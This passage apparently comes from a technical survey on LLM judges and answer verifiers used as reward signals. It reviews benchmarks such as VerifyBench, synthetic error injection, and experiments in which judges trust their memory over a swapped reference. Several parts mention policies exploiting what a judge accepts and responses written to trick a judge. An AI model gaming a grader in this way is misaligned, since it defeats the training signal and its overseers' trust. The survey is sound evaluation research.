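A judge can also score well by reacting to style rather than correctness if the fabricated answers are longer, vaguer or more emphatic than the correct ones. The instruction in *Cooper* to match the length of the correct response removes one such clue, but others are harder to remove. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried having language models insert realistic errors into worked solutions, but the models often announced the mistake or made an implausible one, so the researchers used a program instead.

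Developers can test for clues by training a small classifier on the candidate answers alone, with the question and the reference hidden. If half the answers are correct, the classifier should be right about half the time. A much higher score means the answers contain clues to their labels. Bagaria and colleagues ran this kind of test on rubrics, the written criteria that some judges apply. Classifiers given only the rubric predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance, with some scores above 0.8 even after adjusting for unequal numbers of passes and fails.

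Some wrong answers are recognizably false without the question, so a high score on an answer-only test may reflect factual knowledge rather than surface cues. Anyone who knows that the Declaration of Independence dates from 1776, for example, can reject an answer that dates it to 1781. A classifier limited to features like length, punctuation and stock phrases mostly avoids this problem.

### Whether synthetic damage ranks graders as people do

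A fabricated test set with correct labels can still give different results from real answers with human labels. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, measured the difference for automatic metrics, which are formulas and small models that score a text, usually by its similarity to a reference. They asked a language model to rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage, from a paraphrase (level 0) to severe fabrication (level 5). A good metric should give lower scores to more heavily damaged texts.

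For each metric they computed two rank correlations. The first, r_hum, compares the metric's scores on real system outputs with human ratings. The second, r_syn, compares its scores on the damaged texts with the level of damage, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. They then correlated the two lists across all the metrics:

MC = ρ(r_hum, r_syn).

This "meta-correlation" is 1 if ranking the metrics using the damaged texts gives the same order as ranking them using the human ratings. The experiment covered 28 metric versions (four for each of seven metrics) and six ways of generating the damage (three models, each with and without examples in the prompt).

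| Task | Meta-correlation, lowest to highest of six |
|---|---|
| Questions about Czech topics, in Czech | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Questions about Ukrainian topics, in Ukrainian | 0.61 to 0.82 |
| Reading comprehension in English (MOCHA) | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| Translation from English to Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |

Question answering, the task closest to what judges of answers do, gave the best results, but on MOCHA they depended heavily on which model wrote the damaged answers. Qwen3-30B without examples reached 0.87 and Llama 4 Scout 0.21. The wording of the instructions mattered much less, at least on the Czech questions, where five versions of the damage descriptions gave meta-correlations with a standard deviation below 0.06. The 28 data points are not fully independent, since four versions of one metric tend to rise and fall together.

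The metrics' ranking stayed much more stable than their correlation values when synthetic damage replaced human ratings. On the Czech questions, the best version of chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings and between 0.43 and 0.53 with synthetic damage. BLEU with single words fell from 0.48 to between −0.10 and 0.13. Some metrics still changed rank sharply. A version of COMET that does not use the reference ranked last of the 28 by human ratings but seventh on damage that Llama 3.3 wrote without being given examples, even though that setup's meta-correlation was 0.78.

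Eigler and colleagues did not test LLM judges. If their result extends to judges, a set of fabricated answers could help a developer choose a judge for factual questions, but not estimate how many wrong answers that judge will accept. The same model may also write the wrong answers and grade them, a problem these metrics mostly avoid. Eigler and colleagues consider this kind of circularity critical when the two models match.

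### Judge scores against intended damage

Gharsallah and colleagues tested LLM judges on answers with progressively more altered facts. Their pipeline paraphrases the reference answer, uses a parser to find its factual parts (names, quantities and modifiers) and drops those that overlap with the question. A model ranks the rest by importance. The pipeline keeps the top-ranked parts and divides them into four groups, each mixing more and less important facts. A model then alters one more group for each successive version of the answer. They applied the pipeline to 100 questions that people had typed into Google, producing 500 answers.

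Six open-weight judges, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, scored each answer with access to the reference. Kendall's tau measures how consistently the scores put answers in the intended order. Scores should fall as damage rises, so a perfect grader would get −1. The judges ranged from −0.70 for Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading, to −0.86 for Llama 3.3 70B. RAGAS, a system that splits the answer and the reference into single claims and checks them against each other, got −0.95 with the small model GPT-4o mini. A cheaper variant with open models did about as well.

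Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are less reliable at detecting factual errors. That is a fair reading for long passages damaged to varying degrees, but the test suits RAGAS unusually well because the pipeline makes an answer worse by changing more of its facts, and RAGAS counts how many facts are wrong. The RAGAS score falls from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts that the pipeline leaves unchanged.

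The correlations are also a poor guide to yes-or-no judging. Suppose a judge accepts A0 and rejects A1 to A4, matching the labels "correct" and "damaged". Four of the ten pairs of answers are in the right order and the other six are ties, so tau, in the usual version that allows for ties, is −4 / √(10 × 4), or −0.63. Every judge in the experiment had a better score than that. A judge that accepts A0 to A3 in the independence example, because they answer the question, and rejects only A4 would also get −0.63. A developer who needs rewards of 0 or 1 would do better to report how many answers the judge accepts at each level.

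To check the fabricated errors, the study had human experts write their own damaged versions of answers to 20 questions. Two evaluators then compared these with the pipeline's versions without knowing which was which. Leaving out the paraphrases, 82.5% of the 80 comparisons were ties, and the rest slightly favored the pipeline. But the evaluators barely agreed with each other beyond chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.11). The check also compares only deliberate errors, so it doesn't show whether the fabricated errors resemble the mistakes a model makes when it tries to answer correctly and fails.

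The paper appeared in 2026, but its experiments date from a 2025 workshop version, and its judges are well behind current ones.

### Pairing wrong answers with harmless changes

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present software that tests a judge with changes that should reverse its verdict and changes that should not affect it. A "label flip" rewrites a response so that it should get the opposite verdict, while keeping its topic and structure. Other tests paraphrase the response, alter its spacing, or make it longer or shorter. Using both kinds of change is a clear improvement on a test set with copied references, because a judge that rejects everything will fail the paraphrase tests and one that accepts everything will fail the label flips.

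The judges tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about dangerous requests, they gave the expected verdict on 30 to 70% of label flips, with a mean of 50%, which is no better than chance for a yes-or-no verdict. On paraphrases, the range was 40 to 70%, with a mean of 57.5%. On HarmBench, which covers harmful content more generally, the means were 63% for label flips and 72% for paraphrases.

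These scores are too uncertain to rank the judges. Each FORTRESS test had ten responses, and five right out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The scoring also does not separate grading errors from sensitivity to wording, because it only checks whether the verdict matches the expected label. A judge that misgrades the original response and gives the paraphrase the same verdict fails the paraphrase test, even though the change of wording had no effect. These judges applied safety criteria and had no reference answer, so the percentages do not transfer to judges of factual or mathematical answers, though the paired design does.

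Reviewers accepted the short altered responses without edits. The AgentHarm responses are long records of an AI agent at work, and reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 that a model had altered to violate the criteria, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training interfered. Only two of the 16 records altered to satisfy the criteria needed edits. After the edits, three judges caught 14 of the 16 violations and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11.

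### Made errors and natural ones

Fabrication can supply failures too rare to show up in an ordinary sample. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested several versions of a generative reward model on 1,000 regular responses and 1,000 fabricated bad ones. The bad ones fell into four equal groups: wrong but plausible, irrelevant, without a final answer, and written to trick the judge. Accuracy on regular responses was between 94.9% and 95.3% for every version. These responses showed no benefit from using a program to check the judge's output, since the version without the program was at the top of that range. But that version accepted 15.1% of the fabricated responses that had no final answer, more than the version with the program.

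It is less clear whether success on fabricated errors predicts success on natural ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, tested two detectors on both kinds. The detectors look for errors in optimization models, which use formulas and code to describe a decision problem, such as how to schedule deliveries at the lowest cost. One detector was a single prompted language model, and the other, OptArgus, was a team of specialized ones. The benchmark has 484 correct optimization models checked by experts, 1,266 copies with one inserted error each, and 6,292 attempts by thirteen language models at the same 484 problems, all labeled by experts.

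OptArgus did better than the single model on every part of the test. On inserted errors, its first diagnosis named the right broad category 76.7% of the time, against 72.3%. On the natural attempts, its F1 score for detecting whether there was any error was 0.617, against 0.521. It also raised far fewer false alarms, reporting nothing wrong in 85.3% of the correct models, against 48.3%. The inserted errors therefore ranked the two detectors in the same order as the natural attempts did, but this is only one comparison, and a random ranking would have agreed half the time. The scores on inserted and natural errors use different measures, so they cannot show whether natural errors were harder to find.

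Each fabricated item has exactly one error, while a natural attempt may have none or several. Natural errors are also spread very unevenly across categories, with 1,126 attempts containing errors in the variables and only 92 in the objective. This imbalance had little effect on OptArgus's overall F1, which was 0.512 with the four broad categories weighted equally and 0.486 with each weighted by its frequency.

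This is indirect evidence about judging answers, because the detectors had to identify what was wrong without a reference solution. A judge usually has a reference and only has to accept or reject the answer.

Wu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that fabricated errors can differ from natural ones. To teach small models to notice and correct their own mistakes, they fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. To test a model, they cut off a solution just after its first error, had the model continue, and checked whether it acknowledged the error. These errors came either from the program that produced the training errors or from a copy of the model trained only on correct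 solutions.

In multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the inserted errors and 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognized 100% of the inserted errors and 78% of the natural ones, but it corrected 99% of the inserted errors and only 40% of the natural ones. Overall accuracy rose by less than 5% in multiplication, and by about 10% in Sudoku for two of the three models.

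Wu and colleagues checked whether the program inserted the right kinds of error in multiplication. They took 100 natural errors from each model and sampled 10,000 inserted errors at the same point in each solution. The samples included exact matches for 99% of Gemma 3's natural errors and at least 95% of those from each of the other two models. The program could therefore make nearly all the right mistakes, but it put them at random places. A model makes its own mistakes where it gives the wrong step a high probability, and it is also less likely to detect them there.

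This experiment used fabricated errors to train models rather than to test judges, and its models were tiny and continued a solution instead of grading a finished one. It applies most closely to a judge that has no reference and comes from the same family as the policy, because such a judge may accept the same mistakes the policy makes. A reference gives the judge something independent to compare with. MiniCheck, a fact-checking model that Gharsallah and colleagues cite, has a similar advantage because it can compare each claim with a source text. It has only 770 million parameters and learned from synthetic errors, yet it matches GPT-4 on a benchmark of factual claims.

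Natural errors can be hard for a judge to detect without a reference answer. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes a system that turns questions about road crashes into database queries, and a judge that checks the results. The system got 242 of 297 results right, and the judge accepted 33 of the 55 wrong ones (60%). Giving the judge definitions of the database columns reduced the number it wrongly accepted only to 31. Because these errors came from a fairly accurate system, they are probably more plausible than fabricated ones, but the study did not test the judge on fabricated errors.

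Some developers use real responses instead of fabricated ones. For *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the developers had people label pairs of real responses and reference answers, especially pairs that rule-based programs misjudge, and measured their generative reward model against those labels. They also had a policy attempt each problem N times, and compared how often the reward model picks a correct attempt with how often at least one attempt is correct. The gap is the share of problems on which the reward model picks one of the policy's own mistakes even though a correct attempt is available.

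## Human-labelled answers from real models: VerifyBench and its hard version

The labelled responses behind *MiniMax-M1* were for its developers' own use. VerifyBench, which Yan and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is a public test of the same kind. Its candidate answers are models' attempts at the problems, and people labelled them.

Yan and colleagues took questions from 41 sources and sorted them by whether the answer was a number, a mathematical expression, a multiple-choice option or a short text. Twenty-two models answered the questions, and at least two annotators compared each answer with the reference answer. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, so a judge gives 2,000 verdicts.

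Because each question is paired with a right and a wrong answer, a judge that guesses from the question alone is right only half the time. In many other test sets, a judge could do better by guessing that answers to hard-looking questions are wrong. However, a question could enter this set only if the sampled answers included both a right one and a wrong one, so the set leaves out questions that every model gets wrong. False positives on those questions do the most damage in training.

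### Scores with and without the reference

A rule-based verifier scored 66.95% on VerifyBench, GPT-4o scored 93.15% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 95.85%. Half the answers are correct, so accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and J (recall minus the false-positive rate) is twice the accuracy minus one. J is therefore about 0.34 for the rule-based verifier, 0.86 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-120B. Yan and colleagues also ran a training experiment, but these are static scores, measured before any policy could learn what the judge accepts.

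The rules were those of Math-Verify, a library for comparing mathematical answers. If it accepted no wrong answers, its score implies a recall of only 34%. It probably missed many of the correct answers because they were of kinds it was not written for. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the same library on a different collection of model answers and found an accuracy of 86.70% on mathematics but 53.76% on multiple-choice questions. Its F1 score on the multiple-choice questions was 5.88%, which corresponds to a recall of about 3% if it accepted no wrong options. A single score for "rules" therefore applies only to the program and mix of questions tested. GPT-4o's accuracy was between 95.8% and 97.4% on all four of the question types in *xVerify*.

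When Yan and colleagues withheld the reference answer, the judges' accuracy fell by up to about 19 points. If a judge's accuracy fell from 93% to 74%, its J would drop from 0.86 to 0.48, a loss of almost half of its learning signal.

Without the reference, the judge has to solve the problem itself. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses this as a convenient way to weaken a strong judge. It removes the reference from the VerifyBench prompt but keeps the same model, binary verdict and human labels. This provides judges of varied quality for testing a statistical method that estimates error rates from repeated verdicts.

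The loss should be small on questions the judge can solve and large on those it can't. If the judge is about as capable as the policy, the questions it can't solve will include many that the policy still gets wrong. The benchmark-wide average may then understate how much the reference matters for the answers that most need checking.

### What happens when disagreement selects the items

GPT-OSS-120B made only 83 mistakes on the 2,000 answers in the standard VerifyBench, which leaves little room to compare strong judges. For VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues had five models judge sampled answers and kept 1,000 on which the models split three to two. Human annotators labelled 709 of these as wrong and 291 as correct.

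A program that rejected every answer would therefore score 70.9%, and several large judges scored less than that. Those judges may still be useful. A judge with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30% would have an accuracy of 70% on this set, slightly below that program's, but its J would be 0.40 instead of zero. Math-Verify scored higher than those judges, at 76.00%, but if it accepted no wrong answers, it recognised only 51 of the 291 correct ones, a recall of 18%.

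In *AutoVerifier*'s comparison, exact string matching scores 50.55% on VerifyBench and 70.76% on the hard set. It scores higher on the hard set because it rejects nearly every answer, and more of the answers there are wrong.

The VerifyBench paper gives the best score on the hard set as 72.4% in its text but 87.9% in its results table. Even the higher score, which means 121 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, is compatible with a wide range of false-positive rates and recall. The false-positive rate would be 17% and recall 100% if every mistake were a wrong answer accepted, compared with zero and 58% if every mistake were a correct answer rejected.

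Anyone who uses a subset has to recalculate the constant-verdict score. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* uses a random sample of 100 hard items, of which 24 are correct. Rejecting everything would score 76% on that sample, five points more than on the full set.

Selection by disagreement also lowers the scores of the five models that took part in it. On every item, either three of them were right or two were. If m is the share of items on which the majority was right, the average accuracy of the five on those verdicts is

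(3m + 2(1 − m)) / 5 = 0.4 + 0.2m,

which is at most 60%, however good the models are.

Suppose five judges are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They split three to two on about 2.3% of answers. The chance that exactly two are wrong is proportional to 0.95³ × 0.05², and the chance that exactly three are wrong is proportional to 0.95² × 0.05³, so the majority is right on 95% of the split items. The five judges therefore average 59% accuracy on these items (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.95). A sixth judge of the same quality, also with independent errors, would score 95% on them, so the 36-point gap comes entirely from selecting items on which the five judges split.

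Real judges share many mistakes, so a sixth judge would usually fall between those two figures. Rerunning the five models with a new prompt or new random samples would also weaken the effect but not remove it. The hard set is still a poor basis for comparing one of the five with a model that was not used in the selection.

VerifyBench-Hard also excludes mistakes that all five models made. A wrong answer that all five accepted produced no disagreement, so it could not enter the set. These are the errors that a second judge is least likely to catch, so a high score on VerifyBench-Hard does not measure a kind of failure that is important to anyone who plans to combine several judges.

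### ByteDance's unstable cases

ByteDance's technical report *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) contains a smaller test with a stronger selection effect. Its Seed-Verifier is a language model that follows grading principles written by people. It reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns YES if the two answers are mathematically equivalent. A second judge, the Seed-Thinking-Verifier, writes a detailed analysis before its verdict. The developers trained it on judging as a task with a checkable result, alongside ordinary mathematical problems.

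| Judge | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on 456 human-labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Verifier | above 98% | 82.7% |
| Seed-Thinking-Verifier | above 99% | 99.3% |

On the 456 human-labelled cases, these percentages amount to 79 mistakes for the Seed-Verifier and three for the Seed-Thinking-Verifier. But the developers chose these cases from those that the Seed-Verifier could not judge consistently. For example, when comparing the same number in two forms, such as 2¹⁹ and 524288, it might answer YES on one occasion and NO on another.

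An unstable verdict harms training by adding noise to the reward. Suppose the reference is 2¹⁹, all eight answers in a training group give 524288, and the judge accepts four of them. GRPO then gives the four accepted answers an advantage of +1 and the other four −1, even though all eight have the same correct final answer.

The test is good evidence that written reasoning fixes this problem, since the Seed-Thinking-Verifier got almost all of the cases right. But because the cases were picked for the Seed-Verifier's weaknesses, the test does not measure how much better the Seed-Thinking-Verifier is in ordinary use. A set picked from the Seed-Thinking-Verifier's own unstable cases would make it look worse too. The figures for training examples suggest a much smaller difference, though they are training statistics and not results from a separate test. The developers also argue that detailed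 reasoning makes the judge harder to exploit, which neither column measures.

Reasoning at this length uses a lot of computing power. ByteDance also reduced the need for long reasoning by changing the questions. The developers rewrote some mathematical problems so that the answer is a whole number, which leaves fewer equivalent forms to recognise. They turned multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, which prevents the policy from guessing but gives the judge more varied answers to compare.

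### A small model trained to compare answers

The xVerify models use less compute. They are fine-tuned only to decide whether a response matches a reference, and they output just the verdict. The model has to find the final answer in a long response, which may contain intermediate results and self-corrections, and then decide whether that answer is equivalent to the reference. Answers count as equivalent if they differ only in symbols ("alpha" and α), algebraic form, wording or minor formatting errors.

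To make the training data, Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses by 19 models to questions from 24 datasets, using eight prompt styles. They selected 36,941 for training and had GPT-4o label each one twice, with different prompts. People checked the harder mathematical problems and any response whose two labels disagreed. People also checked every label in the test data.

Chen and colleagues then expanded the data with harmless variations. They had GPT-4o write three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical answer, changed option letters to numerals, added or removed wrong options, and used over a thousand different wordings for the sentence that states the final answer. This brought the training set to 43,204 examples. The method resembles fabricating test answers, but it mostly adds new forms of real answers, which a judge must be trained on if it tends to reject unfamiliar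 wording.

The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored 96.85% on the xVerify test set, against 96.39% for GPT-4o. Letting GPT-4o reason first raised its score to 96.95%, but also raised the cost of grading the test set from $13.09 to $20.15. On a second set, with questions from seven datasets not used in training, the small model scored 95.53% and GPT-4o scored 96.18%. Reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score on this set to 95.92%.

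Overall accuracy on the second set hides a weakness in mathematics. The smallest model was 91.94% accurate on those questions, but its F1 score was only 80.00%. One rule-based verifier got 79.83% of its verdicts right despite an F1 score of 11.69%, so most of the mathematical answers must have been wrong, and a judge could achieve high accuracy by rejecting them. The 14-billion-parameter version had a higher F1 score, 90.20%.

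VerifyBench provides a test that Chen and colleagues did not design. Every xVerify model they trained scored above 95% on both of their own evaluation sets, but *AutoVerifier* lists the version with 8 billion parameters at 91.95% on VerifyBench and 83.10% on the hard set. GPT-4o also scores about three points lower on VerifyBench than on the xVerify test, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the drop. However, the xVerify models with 7 and 9 billion parameters beat GPT-4o by about a point on the xVerify test, while the 8-billion version trails it by more than a point on VerifyBench. A trained judge's advantage over a general model may depend on the test coming from the same source as its training data.

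### Specialised and general judges in science

A separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares the two kinds of judge directly. It contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. One model, QwQ-32B, answered all of them, averaging 4,553 tokens per response. Two annotators labelled each response and a third person reviewed it. The annotators followed rules for each subject, such as treating "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer. They marked 45% of the responses correct.

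The judges received either the extracted final answer or the whole response, and could generate up to either 8 tokens or about 4,000. Models that always reason before giving a verdict, including Qwen3 and two of the specialised judges, produced no usable verdicts with the 8-token limit. The results below are for whole responses and the longer limit.

| Judge | Kind | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
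| xVerify-9B-C | Specialised | 90.86% | 88.66% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Specialised | 81.91% | 86.36% |
| general-verifier | Specialised | 79.01% | 93.03% |
| Qwen3-14B | General | 91.11% | 93.68% |
| Qwen3-32B | General | 84.69% | 90.31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General | 82.35% | 75.90% |

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised judges are more accurate, while general ones accept more of the correct answers. The table supports this only in part. Qwen3-14B, a general model, has the highest accuracy and recall, and two specialised judges are less accurate than every general model shown. The main difference in the table is between xVerify and most other judges.

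The benchmark does not list false-positive rates, but they follow from accuracy A and recall R. If 45% of the answers are correct, the false-positive rate is 1 − (A − 0.45R) / 0.55, which is about 7% for xVerify-9B-C and 11% for Qwen3-14B. xVerify is stricter, so it rejects more correct answers and accepts fewer wrong ones. The two judges' J values are almost equal, at 0.81 for xVerify and 0.83 for Qwen3, so neither is clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

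The accuracy figures are more trustworthy than the recall figures. An xVerify model writes only a short verdict, so a longer output limit should make almost no difference to its results. But the recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models are exactly swapped between the two limits in every subject, probably because they were switched in one of the published tables. In mathematics, the recall of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also drops oddly, from 91.99% with the short limit to 47.51% with the long one, although its accuracy barely changes (78.18% and 77.88%).

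Scores for different subjects, like those on VerifyBench-Hard, should be compared with the score of a judge that gives every answer the same verdict. The published physics percentages are consistent with a set of 997 answers, 876 of them correct. Accepting all 997 would score about 88%, more than the 86.66% reported for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most judges' high physics scores, often above 90%, partly reflect how often QwQ-32B was right. Because QwQ-32B wrote every response, the benchmark also covers only that model's style and mistakes.

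### When equivalence depends on the question

By August 2026 the scores on VerifyBench were close to the top of the scale. *AutoVerifier* reports these results:

| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string matching | 50.55% | 70.76% |
| Math-Verify | 66.95% | 76.00% |
| xVerify-8B-I | 91.95% | 83.10% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55% | 87.90% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with the benchmark's prompt | 96.30% | 90.29% |
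| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.60% | 91.90% |
| AutoVerifier | 96.75% | 92.43% |

AutoVerifier combines GPT-5.4-Mini with a library of small programs. To build the library, its developers ran the judge on 5,000 labelled examples and grouped its recurring mistakes. GPT-5.5 then wrote a "rule card" for each group, with examples, counterexamples and conditions when the rule should not apply. If a program could apply the rule, GPT-5.5 wrote one that returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". The developers kept a program only if it caused no new errors on the 5,000 examples. They put rules that needed judgement into the language model's prompt. In use, the programs run first, and the language model judges only the answers on which they all abstain.

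AutoVerifier's lead over CoSineVerifier, a model that can run calculations, is three answers on VerifyBench and about five on the hard set, well within sampling error. The comparison with AutoVerifier's own language model alone is more informative, because both versions judged the same answers. On the 978 hard items used, the programs decided 372 without a mistake and corrected 19 of the language model's errors, raising accuracy from 90.49% to 92.43%. A control with only obvious checks, such as identical numbers or option letters, did not have this effect and turned 15 correct verdicts into wrong ones across VerifyBench and its hard version.

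The prompt can affect a judge's score more than any of this. The VerifyBench paper reports that the small model Qwen3-4B scored 72.40% on the hard set, while *AutoVerifier* measured 90.39% with its own prompt. The 22 items missing from *AutoVerifier*'s copy cannot explain the difference, because even if Qwen3-4B had failed all of them, removing them would raise its original score only to about 74%. A hard set built from disagreements among one group of judges may include many answers that are easy to judge with a clearer instruction.

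Across four benchmarks, the programs corrected 149 errors by GPT-5.4-Mini, which show what is still difficult for a good judge. The largest group, with 38 errors, involved invalid or conflicting outputs, where a response gives no usable final answer or more than one. Another 22 involved numbers and units. In one construction example, the question asks for a torque in newton metres, the reference is "6.79Nm" and the candidate is "6.79". The candidate is correct because the question specifies the unit. If the question had not specified the unit, the same answer would be incomplete.

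Some pairs cannot be judged without knowing what the question requires. The expression 1 + 3.14 is a wrong answer to a problem that requires the exact value 1 + π, but may be acceptable in an applied problem where rounding is expected. Capitalization seldom matters in a short answer, and the annotators of the science benchmark treated "a" and "A" as the same. In genetics, however, it can change the answer, since AaCCRr and AaCCrr are different genotypes. AutoVerifier's developers had to revise an early rule that ignored case because it was unsafe for such answers.

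*AutoVerifier* treats these conventions as assumptions that annotators make and a judge can learn. Learning them is a reasonable way to raise agreement with the labels, but it means some of the remaining progress on a benchmark consists of learning its annotators' habits. Two careful graders could allow different amounts of rounding, and a policy would get different rewards from each.

AutoVerifier's developers examined 80 answers on which it still disagreed with the labels, 20 from each of the four benchmarks, to see how much it could still improve. They attributed 53 of the disagreements to faulty labels or ambiguity and 27 to real mistakes by the judge. They could see both the label and the verdict when deciding, which may have favoured their system. If the same proportion holds for VerifyBench-Hard, about 49 of its 74 remaining disagreements concern doubtful items. Those 49 items make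 up about 5% of the set, so a judge could score much above 95% only by reproducing doubtful labels.

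## When the reference contradicts what the judge believes

A judge given a reference answer can compare the candidate with the reference, as its prompt instructs, or check the candidate against an answer recalled from training. When the recalled answer is correct, both methods accept the true answer and reject the fabricated one, so a high score on an ordinary verification set doesn't show which method the judge used. VerifyBench's judges did worse without the reference, so they must have used it for some questions, but they may have relied on recall for the rest. The method matters for hard questions because a judge that compares can grade answers to questions it could not answer itself.

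### One question, four cases

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two methods by swapping the reference for a wrong answer. Each question has an original reference, a swapped reference, and a candidate answer matching each. Pairing both references with both candidates gives four cases, and the judge should accept a candidate only if it matches the reference shown.

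For the question "Who is Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*?", the original reference is Shere Khan, the tiger, and the swapped reference is Bing Russell, an American actor. The table shows the verdicts of a judge that compares the answer with the reference, which are the correct verdicts, and those of judges with three other habits.

| Reference | Candidate | Compares | Recalls | Accepts only if reference and memory both agree | Accepts if either agrees |
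|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |

All four judges get the first two rows right, and those are the only rows an ordinary test contains. The measure in the study is the Reference-Polarity Accuracy Gap,

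RPAG = ACCᵒ − ACCˢ,

where ACCᵒ is accuracy with the original references and ACCˢ is accuracy with the swapped ones. The gap is zero for the judge that compares, 100 points for the one that recalls, and 50 points for each of the other two. Each reference comes with one answer to accept and one to reject, so a judge with an ACCˢ of 50% does no better than chance at telling whether an answer matches the swapped reference.

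### What thirteen judges did

Lee and colleagues took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about people and works) and SciQ (school science), and 452 from FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). For a random swap, they replaced the reference with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as another person's name. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable mistake, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland. They kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges marked it correct.

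These are the results for seven of the judges on SciQ with random swaps:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the answer that matches the swapped reference | Accepts the original answer despite the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
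| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |

With the original references, the judges' scores lie within seven points of each other. With the swapped ones, they range from 35% to 95%. (The published figures for single cases do not all average exactly to the overall accuracies, but for swapped references in this table the difference is under a point.)

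Once the reference changed, GPT-4o accepted only 14.5% of the original answers, while a judge answering from memory alone would have accepted nearly all of them. It behaved much more like a judge that accepts an answer only if the reference and its own memory agree, which almost never happens after a swap. Qwen2.5-72B came closer to answering from memory alone. It accepted the original answer more often than the answer that matched the new reference, so its J (recall minus the false-positive rate) was about −0.30, worse than the 0 expected from a coin flip.

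Judges failed most often when both the reference and the candidate were swapped, although this looks like the easiest case because the candidate just restates the reference in a sentence. Nine of the thirteen judges had their lowest accuracy in this case on SciQ with random swaps, and nine did on NQ-Open. GPT-5, Qwen2.5-72B and the two reasoning versions of Qwen3 failed more often by accepting the original answer.

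Larger models did not do better. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap grew from 42 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 49 for the 32-billion-parameter version and 58 for the 72-billion one. Models trained to reason before answering did better, but by varying amounts. The gap was 49 points for the ordinary Qwen3-30B and 14 for its reasoning version, but 44 and 40 for the same two versions of Qwen3-4B. GPT-5's gap never exceeded three points on any dataset, so Lee and colleagues go too far in calling the failure a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. The failure still matters for the small judges that often supply training rewards. Ramos and colleagues used a version of Qwen3-4B for this purpose, and in the swap experiment the ordinary version accepted only 18.3% of the answers that matched a randomly swapped science reference.

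### When a judge overrules its reference

A judge's "belief" here is the answer it gives from the question alone. Several comparisons suggest that a judge is less likely to follow a contradicting reference when its belief is firm. The gap was larger on FreshQA's questions about permanent facts than on those about fast-changing ones. It was also larger when the swapped reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one, perhaps because a judge has a firmer belief about whether someone as famous as Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man.

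A further experiment used questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges can follow a reference if it does not contradict what they believe. But in this experiment the original reference contradicted the judge, so judges that always sided with their own beliefs would have done worse with it, and the gap would have been clearly negative. A gap near zero means that the judges followed the dataset's answer about as well as their own, so conflict alone does not explain the failures. The judges tended to get these questions wrong, so their beliefs were probably weak, and some of the conflicts were slight. For example, for a word meaning the separation of church and state, the reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism".

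Prompting helped GPT-4o only a little. The standard prompt, from the factual benchmark SimpleQA, asks for a comparison with a "gold target" without mentioning that the target may be wrong. Adding an instruction to grade only by the target and ignore outside knowledge reduced the gap on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Worked examples with swapped references did not reduce the gap (49.2 points).

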